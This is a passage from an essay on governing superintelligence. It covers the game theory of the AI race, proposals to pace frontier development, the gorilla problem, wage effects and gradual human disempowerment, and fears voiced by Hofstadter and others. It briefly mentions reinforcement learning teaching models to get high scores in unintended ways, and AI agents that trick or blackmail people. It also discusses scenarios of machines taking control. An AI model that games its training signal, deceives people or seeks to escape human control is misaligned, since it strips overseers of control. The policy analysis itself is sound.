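If B holds back, A gets more by racing (4 instead of 3). If B races, A still gets more by racing (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both race, even if neither is reckless, and each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term that *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applied to the AI companies.

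But governments terrified of the singularity would not value winning the race at 4. Suppose both players believe there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster if only one of them races and a 25 per cent chance if both do, and that each would lose 10 points in a disaster. Each player's expected loss is then 2 points if one races and 2.5 if both do.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
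| A races | 2, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

A player should still race if its rival races, but it should now hold back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. The difficulty is that each player has to trust the other to hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will. If the disaster meant losing only 6 points, A would need to be about 78 per cent sure. If the loss were below 5 points, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

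The players will both hold back only if both believe in the danger. If B thinks the danger is nonsense, B will race regardless of what A does, and A will then race too, however frightened A is.

Verification can also turn the first game into an assurance game, even if nobody expects a disaster. Suppose A promises to hold back only while B does, and inspectors sometimes detect B's cheating early enough for A to catch up. B gets 3 by holding back, 4 by cheating undetected and 2 by cheating and being caught, so holding back is better on average if inspectors catch more than half of all cheating in time. An agreement is also more likely to last if there are few developers. If each has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 90 per cent with two developers, 77 per cent with five and 36 per cent with twenty.

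Vinge's conclusion therefore holds best for many rivals who can't inspect one another and don't expect a disaster. He was also less fatalistic than he sounds in his most quoted line. Later in the same paper, he wrote that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and that people are free to set the initial conditions, although it may not be clear which push would help.

### What states have restrained before

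Countries have cooperated well when cheating was visible or brought little benefit. A fairly small number of companies made the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they could develop substitutes, so every country eventually joined the 1987 treaty to phase those chemicals out. Nuclear weapons are harder to limit because they bring a large military advantage. Only nine countries have them, far fewer than could build them, partly because inspectors can monitor the plants that make the fuel. But the United States and the Soviet Union still built tens of thousands of warheads.

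Agreements did worse where inspection was weak or the weapon was very useful. The 1972 ban on biological weapons included no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running an enormous weapons programme. In 1899, the great powers agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and by the First World War they were bombing cities from the air.

The closest precedent for a limit on AI, rather than a ban, may be the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the leading navies' battleships. Battleships are hard to hide, and the limits mostly held until Japan withdrew in the 1930s. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed by building those instead.

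AI has some of the features that make restraint easier. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and very few factories make the advanced chips they use. But people can copy software, and a training run looks much like any other heavy computing from the outside. Outsiders overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used for its 2026 models, so inspectors may learn less than they would like from counting chips. The rewards for cheating could also be far larger than they were under limits on battleships.

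### From a ban to a speed limit

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did people from opposite ends of American politics. The statement is the most direct answer to Vinge, but it includes no mechanism for enforcing the ban or for assuring each country that the others are complying.

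The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, is about that missing mechanism. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by SmarterX. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers, including Amodei, Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI endorsed the effort and said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

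By September, Amodei thought that time had come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that he had seen little point in the pause others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he thought that even an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company with access similar to that of employees, like the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. The companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

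In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation. The outline includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

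Such a wait lengthens the generation time. Suppose each loop takes three months and doubles AI efficiency, and that a company makes no progress while it waits. The table shows the effect.

| Wait per trip | Gain in efficiency after one year |
|---|---|
| None | 16-fold |
| 14 days | 11-fold |
| 60 days | 5-fold |
| 90 days | 4-fold |

With a 90-day wait before researchers could use each new model, a millionfold gain would take about ten years instead of five. The real delay would be shorter, because they could keep working with the older model during the wait. A fixed wait also rules out singular growth, but it doesn't limit how large the gap eventually becomes.

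Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development. He thinks a pause is infeasible and would mean giving up great benefits, and that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### A limit on the gap itself

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limiting how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. In 2023, they and Sutskever argued in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Altman and Brockman have not given up on building superintelligence, and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep making AI smarter. But they now say they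 would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reason for proposing limits: even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI is therefore worried about the size of the gap as well as the AI's goals. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit.

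Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But without an outside judge, each company would decide for itself whether it had met that condition, so its rivals would get little assurance from the proposal.

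Any such limit also requires a way to measure the gap, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity has remained useful while models have outgrown many benchmarks, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would not account for.

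However, perplexity does not measure how far a model's abilities are from people's. Language models could already predict text better than humans when they were still worse at nearly everything else. It is also not known which level of perplexity would be dangerous. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

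Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December. He welcomed the data and the idea of shared measures but had three objections to using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's own record shows, so a limit could block a weaker model and allow a stronger one. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 had a worse loss, about 0.902, but scored 149. A rule against going below 0.89, for example, would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

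He also objected that companies could change the number by adjusting how they train or test a model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give words containing Z a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, and it may not always be clear what counts as cheating.

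Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he warned "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get high scores in ways its developers never intended. The cap would shift effort to a substitute, as happened with the cruisers, but this substitute might be worse than what the agreement limited.

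Each company also tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. This is probably the easiest problem to solve. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create a shared test.

Larsen and colleagues are more worried about what companies would do while the cap was in force. Researchers could keep discovering better algorithms without using them in large training runs. If the agreement then collapsed, or somebody stole the algorithms, AI could quickly reach the level it would have reached without the cap. They still support the cap, because the delay would be useful and companies could improve the standard later. But they suspect that existing pretrained models are already good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher through further training alone. If so, the cap would come too late to prevent the most important step.

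Limiting what goes into AI research would avoid some of these problems. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that auditors check how each company divides its computing power, and that companies then limit the share they use to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent AI from taking control. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how the company allocates computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. These figures could show whether the loop is speeding up and whether people can still supervise it, but they don't measure the gap either.

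### The case against the limits

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. The charge has some force because audits and embedded evaluators cost a large company a much smaller share of its revenue than they cost a new one. A rule that slows everyone equally also tends to preserve companies' current ranking, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Competition law also normally forbids a few producers from agreeing to hold back, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

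A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still reduce the danger. The effect on competition would depend on the details. If the wait applied only to models well beyond the current best, it would slow the leader most and let others catch up. Karpf shares the doubts about the companies' motives with people who want fewer rules, but he thinks the AI industry should not be left to regulate itself.

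Others oppose slowing down, no matter who proposes it. They argue that delay harms people, such as patients who die before AI helps find a cure, and that competition makes products safer because customers want AI they can rely on. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, includes this view among seven possible US strategies in a paper summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. Competition probably reduces the failures that customers notice, but it gives companies much less reason to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

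China is the hardest problem for any American limit. If the Chinese government doesn't share the fear of disaster, or can't verify what American companies are doing, the two countries are back in the first game. The United States could slow down by less than its lead without being overtaken, but that would gain only limited time. RAND treats the feasibility of restraint as an open question and recommends investing now in ways to verify an agreement, so that the option exists if it's needed. If countries won't cooperate, the alternative is coercion. In the strategy RAND calls deterrence, the United States would halt its own most advanced development and, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes that continued.

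## How less capable minds fare beside more capable ones

If no limit on the gap holds, the animal analogy becomes an argument about power. Gorillas are stronger than people, but people decide whether gorillas keep their forests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls our version of this the *gorilla problem*. A Cato Institute review of his book *Human Compatible* (2019) quotes his account of it. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that became human, and gorillas now have no future beyond the one we choose to allow them. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the argument in three steps:

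1. Our intelligence gives us power over the world and over other species.
2. We will build machines with superhuman intelligence.
3. So we face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities far more powerful than we are.

Russell defines "power" as the ability to achieve your objectives regardless of what others want or do. The argument therefore shows that our future would depend on the machines' goals, but not that those goals would be bad for us. Russell expects them to be bad if developers keep giving machines fixed objectives, because nobody can list everything people care about. He compares this to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two.

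Vinge wrote in 1993 that extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and suggested thinking about the different ways people relate to animals. He expected superintelligent machines to have plenty of work for minds of roughly human ability, as components of larger systems. Some of these minds might only process signals, while others might seem very human but have a single-minded dedication that we would treat as a mental illness. None of them would need to be biological, but they might be the closest thing to humans that remained.

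### What living with humans has meant for animals

Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) divides up the total weight of the world's mammals, about 1.1 billion tonnes.

| Group | Share of mammal biomass |
|---|---|
| Cattle | 38% |
| People | 36% |
| Other livestock and pets | 21% |
| Wild mammals, on land and at sea | 5% |

The world's dogs now weigh about as much in total as all wild land mammals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. Since then, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, the wild total has fallen to about 60 million tonnes, while the total weight of people has risen by about 700 per cent.

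Large animals suffered most of their losses much earlier. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses the genomes of 139 surviving species to infer how their populations changed, and finds that 91 per cent of them declined. It estimates that the total number and weight of large animals fell by 92 to 95 per cent over the past 50,000 years, and that the spread of humans explains the timing better than changes in climate do. More than 178 other species of large mammal died out, according to Ritchie (2021). Genomes are indirect evidence of population size, but if these estimates are roughly right, people did much of the damage with spears and fire, when they were far less capable relative to other animals than they are now.

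Counting extinctions also understates the harm. Greenspoon and colleagues found that the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70 per cent since the 1850s, though only about 2 per cent of their species have died out. Likewise, if we knew only that humanity would survive superintelligence, we would know little about how many people would survive or how they would live.

Very little of this came from hatred of animals. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* attributes biodiversity loss mainly to changes in land use, and reports that livestock occupy more than a quarter of the world's land. Farmers who clear a forest harm the animals in it because they want the land. Carlsmith, in *Killing the ants*, similarly describes ordinary consumption as entangled with harms that we allow because we put something else first. Indifference can also help a species by accident. Wild boar have benefited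 because people displaced wolves and other predators, according to Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals*.

Animals that are useful to people face a different danger. Cattle have a greater total weight than any other kind of mammal, including humans, because people want beef and milk. Judged by numbers alone, domestication has been very good for them, though their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. Cattle can live for about twenty years, but farmers usually slaughter those they raise for beef before the age of three. Vinge's single-minded components are more like cattle than like the mammoths people hunted.

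Pets and protected species have done better. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand, because rangers guard them and tourists pay to see them. Whales have begun to recover since most countries stopped hunting them. By then, few people needed whale oil, so those countries gave up little by stopping. People tend to protect animals they like when they don't have to give up much to do it.

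This is somewhat encouraging, since a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing us. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so machines could leave us our sunlight and collect the rest. But they would have to care about us at least slightly. Builders almost never move an ants' nest before pouring the foundations, even though they could usually do it for a few pounds.

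### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike gorillas, who had no say in what humans would want, people can try to choose their machines' goals. Russell proposes machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because if they wanted to, that would suggest it was about to do something they did not want.

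People's influence could fade as machines design their own successors. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing on its concern for people intact, that concern has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving fifty generations. If each generation's chance is 99.9 per cent, the figure rises to about 95 per cent. A machine that cared about people would try hard to pass this concern on, and might be better at doing so than we are. The concern could therefore last if people get the first few generations right, but they may not be able to correct a mistake later.

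Today's models also learned from human writing, which says a great deal about fairness and looking after the weak, whereas humans learned nothing comparable from gorillas. But human writing also contains our excuses for mistreating animals, and its influence will probably shrink as models learn more from their own attempts at tasks.

Our ability to talk with machines should last longer, because a machine would still understand English as it became more intelligent. People can tell it what hurts them, make it an offer or appeal to a promise it has made. But it could also manipulate us through language more easily than we can manipulate gorillas that way.

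Unlike animals, people own land, power stations and chips, and courts enforce their claims. This is a large advantage today, but it lasts only while those who can enforce the law are willing to. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Indigenous nations and broke many of them once it was strong enough. One argument is that machines would need property law to deal with one another, and that taking our property would make their own less secure. But slave-owning societies kept owners' property secure for centuries while denying slaves any rights. Machines could likewise protect one another's property while denying us any rights.

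### Trade between unequal partners

People who expect a superintelligence to have no use for us sometimes say that we don't trade with ants. *We Don't Trade With Ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that we don't because we can't tell ants what we want or get them to keep an agreement, not because ants have nothing to offer. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as clearing out pipes or cleaning the outsides of skyscrapers. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, so Grace guesses that a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar, probably less than a human cleaner would charge. Both sides would also gain if ants agreed to leave our houses and we agreed not to kill them.

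A superintelligence could make such offers to us. Grace accepts that machines will probably learn to do everything we can do, which would leave us with less to offer them than ants could offer us. But she doubts we would become completely useless, because even someone with no skills can agree to get out of the way. That kind of deal is not much comfort, since it depends on the machine preferring to bargain rather than fight.

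Economists have a more general argument for trade, based on *comparative advantage*. Suppose a machine can produce 100 designs or inspect 10 buildings in an hour, while a person can produce one design or inspect one building. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 10 designs for each building it inspects, while the person gives up only one. If the machine gives the person 5 designs to inspect a building, it saves 5, and the person ends up with 5 designs instead of 1. Any rate between 1 and 10 designs per inspection benefits both.

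The same example shows why the person might starve. The machine will never trade more than 10 designs for an inspection, and it can produce 10 designs in a tenth of an hour. A person's hourly wage therefore can't exceed a tenth of the price of an hour of machine time.

| Price of a machine-hour | Highest human wage per hour | Highest pay for an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $80 |
| $10 | $1 | $8 |
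| $1 | $0.10 | $0.80 |

If a person needs at least $3 a day to stay alive, wages fall below that once an hour of machine time costs less than $3.75. The person still has a comparative advantage in inspecting buildings, and the machine would still gain by hiring them, but they can't live on what it would pay. Something similar happened to horses. Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, even though horses could still do some jobs.

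According to *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people will stay in work only if their wages are low enough to compete with the cost of computing power but high enough to be worth accepting. In its model, people can keep their jobs and still earn less, because AI increases output and lowers its price. Managing the machines is not necessarily a safe job either. In one version of the model, when AI gets better at coordinating work, some human coordinators lose their jobs while all the human specialists stay employed.

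How far wages fall depends on what else grows. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* considers AI that can replace people in every job, including physical ones. It starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

output = A × L^a × K^b

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital, such as factories and roads. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is *a* × A × L^(a − 1) × K^b. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 for land, which is fixed. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84 per cent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall by 37 per cent, and a 58 per cent improvement in technology would offset that fall.

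Epoch AI thinks it plausible that wages could therefore rise for many years after such AI arrives. But technology can't improve forever, and land and energy would stay scarce. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and the survivors' labor became more valuable. Machines would remove that floor, since they could keep working for less than the cost of a person's food, and demand for land to run more computers on might raise the price of farmland. Epoch AI guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. People could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity, but their survival would then depend on what they owned or on other people's goodwill, rather than on their work.

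All of this assumes that the stronger side respects the bargain. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that can steal from people, trade with them or ignore them. If people produce goods to sell, it always steals them, because it gains more from theft than from trade. So people produce only what they need to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. To get anything more, the superintelligence has to pay in advance and wait for people to make it, which is worthwhile if it is patient enough. For example, if trade is worth 10 to it and ignoring people is worth 8, it will pay as long as it values a delayed gain at 80 per cent or more of an immediate one.

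The model shows that weakness doesn't rule out trade, even without any law. But it assumes that robbing people who have almost nothing is worse for the superintelligence than leaving them alone. That assumption would fail if the superintelligence wanted the land they lived on, or could replace them with machines that were better trading partners.

### Why a stronger mind might be kind

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, suggested another model at a conference in August 2025. A mother and her baby were the only case he could think of in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it. The baby can't force her to do anything, but her instincts make its crying hard to ignore. Hinton wanted developers to give AI something like these instincts, though he admitted nobody yet knew how.

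The example shows that a large gap in ability can coexist with devotion. It also suggests that the machine has to care about us for our own sake, since we won't be able to make it obey. But maternal care evolved over millions of years because mothers who looked after their babies passed on more of their genes, and machines have no such history. The instinct is also mostly limited to a mother's own children, and it sometimes fails even there. A baby can control when it gets fed, but it has no control over larger decisions such as where the family lives. Most babies also grow up to be their mothers' equals, whereas people who did not enhance themselves would remain dependent on the machines. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, rejected the comparison at the same conference and argued for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

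Vinge described a rule that would not depend on instinct. He remembered hearing in the 1960s that Good had proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He could not find where Good had written it. *Silver Rule* quotes almost the same advice from a much older source, a letter about slaves by the Roman philosopher Seneca. Vinge found the rule wonderful and paradoxical, but said most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is so hard to say what anyone gains by following it.

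Suppose a machine loses 1 unit of value by treating people well and would gain 100 if some future, stronger machine treated it well. Treating people well is then worthwhile if it raises the machine's chance of good treatment by more than one percentage point. But the stronger machine would need a reason to care how its predecessor had treated people. It might have one if it expected a still stronger successor to judge it in the same way. A whole series of minds could therefore follow a rule of rewarding kindness to weaker minds, as long as each thought it might not be the last. Any mind confident that nothing would surpass it could ignore the rule, and if its predecessors expected this, they would have less reason to follow it too.

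Vinge also made a more modest case for the rule, arguing that if people managed to follow it, that might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is. The evidence from our own behaviour is mixed. Many countries now have laws against cruelty to animals, which few had two centuries ago, but *Livestock–wildlife interactions* projects that animal farming will keep growing.

### Losing influence without an attack

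People might lose power to machines even if the machines never seize it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Voting and consumer choice matter too, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

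They describe how it could disappear. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and faster, and those that insist on close human supervision lose to those that don't. Less of the economy's income then goes to workers, so companies have less reason to make what people want. (Labour has received about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of that output.) Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits and no longer need most citizens' work or cooperation. People could try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but the companies that gained from automation would use their wealth to influence the state. All of this could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked.

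In the milder version, *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich but control less and less. Suppose people direct 90 per cent of the economy at first, and their part grows by 3 per cent a year while the machine-directed part grows by 30 per cent. After twenty years people would be about 80 per cent richer but would direct only about 8 per cent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the countries around them.

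In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get even basic necessities, because machines outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues also imagine people living like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. People would be worse off than real cattle in one respect, because a farmer feeds cattle to sell them and nobody would need to keep people for that reason.

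*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence, which could easily prove false. Mass unemployment might bring down governments or ruin the customers who pay for AI, and either could stop the process well before people became irrelevant. People would also have votes and property throughout the early stages, and AI advisers that worked for them could warn them what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing the problem isn't enough, because any company or country that held back alone would fall behind, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma but with many more players.

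Countries funded mainly by oil give some idea of how governments behave when they don't need their citizens' taxes. Many are autocracies, which supports Kulveit and colleagues. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. It put much of the money into a fund for the whole population, and countries that set up something similar before AI replaces most workers might do as well. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army, and in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, machines would do those jobs too.

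## Why the prospect is felt as traumatic

Losing land, wages or political influence to machines would hurt anybody. Douglas Hofstadter's distress needs more explaining, because he felt it before machines had taken anything from him. It is also surprising because he had always held that a computer could in principle think, and his Pulitzer Prize-winning book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) is about how a mind can arise from mindless parts.

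### How Hofstadter lost his confidence

Hofstadter began thinking about minds and computers around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program. He found the goal of making such rigid machines behave fluidly fascinating, but thought it was hundreds of years away. He thought human-level AI was at least "one hundred Nobel prizes away", a phrase he took from the mathematician Jack Schwartz. He didn't expect even his children to live to see it, so he had no reason to worry.

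Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program would beat everybody at chess unless it was generally intelligent. He also predicted that a program could not write music like Chopin's or Bach's without making its own way through the world and feeling what happened to it. He later said of the prediction about music, "I would have staked my life on it."

Deep Blue refuted the chess prediction in 1997 by searching huge numbers of positions, without any general intelligence. Hofstadter took this calmly. He wrote that we had simply learned that chess is more mechanical than we had realised, as we had learned about arithmetic from earlier computers. Human intelligence still seemed profound and mysterious to him.

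Music upset Hofstadter much more. The composer David Cope had written a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI) that imitated famous composers. Hofstadter played one of its Chopin-style mazurkas at his piano and felt deeply troubled. During a lecture at the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI, and asked the audience which was which. Many of the school's music theorists and composers got it wrong.

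In May 2014, Hofstadter told a group of about twenty Google engineers that he was terrified. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former doctoral student, attended and describes the meeting in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). Several of the engineers had gone into AI because of his book, and they seemed baffled. He strongly doubted Kurzweil's forecasts but could not dismiss them, and he did not want his children to be "left in the dust". Mitchell came to think his main fear was that creativity, emotion and perhaps even consciousness would turn out to be too easy to produce. He told her afterwards that if a small chip could trivialise a mind like Chopin's, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about.

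A cheap program that composed only as well as Chopin would confirm that fear, even if the program were not superintelligent.

By June 2023, language models had also made him afraid of being surpassed. In a podcast interview that month, he called it "a very traumatic experience" when your core beliefs about the world start to collapse, and said it was worse because people seemed about to be eclipsed. He thought about it every day, and it depressed him more than anything had for a very long time. He felt diminished and "extremely inferior" beside systems that knew so much more and worked so much faster than he did. It almost seemed to him that people deserved to be eclipsed, because they forget things and contradict themselves.

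Hofstadter was much less impressed by AI in an essay for *The Atlantic* published within days of the interview's first wide coverage. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports both. GPT-4 had written an account, in Hofstadter's voice, of why he wrote his most famous book. He called it "a travesty from top to bottom" and was baffled that his friends let such systems do intellectual work for them. The two positions are compatible, since he also said in the interview that current models made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people. His testimony is therefore a reaction to a forecast and to what flawed machines had already implied about the human mind, not an account of meeting a superior machine.

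### Other people who felt it, or predicted it

Alan Turing expected this reaction. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), he answered nine objections to thinking machines, including one he called "Heads in the Sand". It holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope that they can't. Turing attributed this objection to our wish to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected the wish to be strongest in intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others do and are more likely to base human superiority on it. He thought the argument didn't need refuting and that consolation would be more appropriate, which he suggested looking for in the transmigration of souls.

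Turing was more serious in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast in May 1951. He said that even if we kept the machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at the right moments, we should "as a species, feel greatly humbled". Pigs or rats might in theory surpass us too, but nobody worries about that because it would take millions of years. Turing thought that if machines ever surpassed us, it would almost certainly be within a thousand years.

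Sigmund Freud described a similar humbling in a 1917 essay about why people resisted psychoanalysis. Behrens Science Museum's *The Fourth Humiliation* (2026) summarises the three blows to human self-love that Freud identified. Copernicus showed that we are not at the centre of the universe, Darwin that we are animals, and Freud himself that we don't fully know or control our own minds. The museum adds AI as a fourth blow. In 1967, the historian Bruce Mazlish had added machines in general.

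The museum also points out that Freud's list is self-serving, because it ranks him with Copernicus and Darwin and allows him to explain disbelief in his theory as wounded pride. People who warn about AI can dismiss doubts in the same way, and the museum comes close to doing so when it suggests that much of the certainty that AI "doesn't really understand" comes from fear of losing our superiority. That fear may motivate some sceptics, but it doesn't affect whether they are right.

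Freud's history is also doubtful. Medieval writers often treated the centre of the universe as its lowest place, and Dante put hell there, so moving the Earth from the centre was not obviously a demotion. Neither Copernicus nor Darwin put anything above us, so people could accept both and still consider themselves the most intelligent beings they knew of.

Vinge was mostly an optimist about technology, but he admitted in his 1993 paper that he would sometimes be more comfortable watching the singularity from a thousand years away instead of twenty. He was uneasy partly because humanity would lose its central place, but also because he thought the singularity contradicted our deepest notions of what it is to be somebody. If minds could merge, copy parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem, it would no longer be clear what "I" referred to. This would trouble even people who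 enhanced themselves and kept up with the machines.

Jakub Pachocki, who is helping to build these machines, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) a night in mid-2023 when an OpenAI project produced the first results that convinced him reasoning models would scale. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would see "machines meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime" and wondering how to alert people. Three years later, he thought nobody was prepared, and he feared engineered diseases and AI agents that trick or blackmail people. He also wrote that developers grow these systems more than they design them, so their overall behaviour "evades a description we can fully understand". He wanted people to stay in control and to find a way to "enshrine an intrinsic value to being human" once AI could do most tasks.

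### Six fears under one word

These people are afraid of at least six different things.

| Fear | What people would lose | Who expresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Their lives or safety | Pachocki, Vinge, and Hofstadter as a possibility |
| Loss of control | The power to decide their own future | Pachocki, Vinge |
| Loss of rank | Their place as the most intelligent beings they know | Turing, Freud, Vinge, Hofstadter |
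| Loss of purpose | Their reasons for working and learning | Pachocki |
| Incomprehension | The ability to follow what is going on around them | Hofstadter, Vinge, Pachocki |
| A broken worldview | Beliefs on which they had built their lives | Hofstadter, Freud, Vinge |

Turing also belongs in the second row if we count another talk, from around 1951, in which he said that we should eventually expect machines to take control. His BBC remark is more useful here because it separates the fear of losing control from the fear of losing rank. People who could turn off the machines' power would keep control but still lose their rank.

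Other pairs can also be separated. A machine that only equaled Chopin would break Hofstadter's worldview without ranking above us. A child born in 2040 might grow up with far more intelligent machines and never have believed that people were supreme, so the child would rank below the machines with their worldview intact. The Riemann proof already gives mathematicians something they can't yet follow, but it has harmed nobody.

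In the 2023 interview, Hofstadter said that if machines overtook us over hundreds of years, that might be okay. Humanity would still lose its rank, but no one person would have to watch everything they believed being overturned. So by "traumatic" he seems to have meant mostly the collapse of a person's worldview, made worse by how fast it happens. He may also have had in mind that a slower change would give people more time to prevent harm.

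The fears should also fade at different rates. People born after the change will start with a new worldview and won't have to lose the old one, but a loss of control or purpose could last as long as the machines do.

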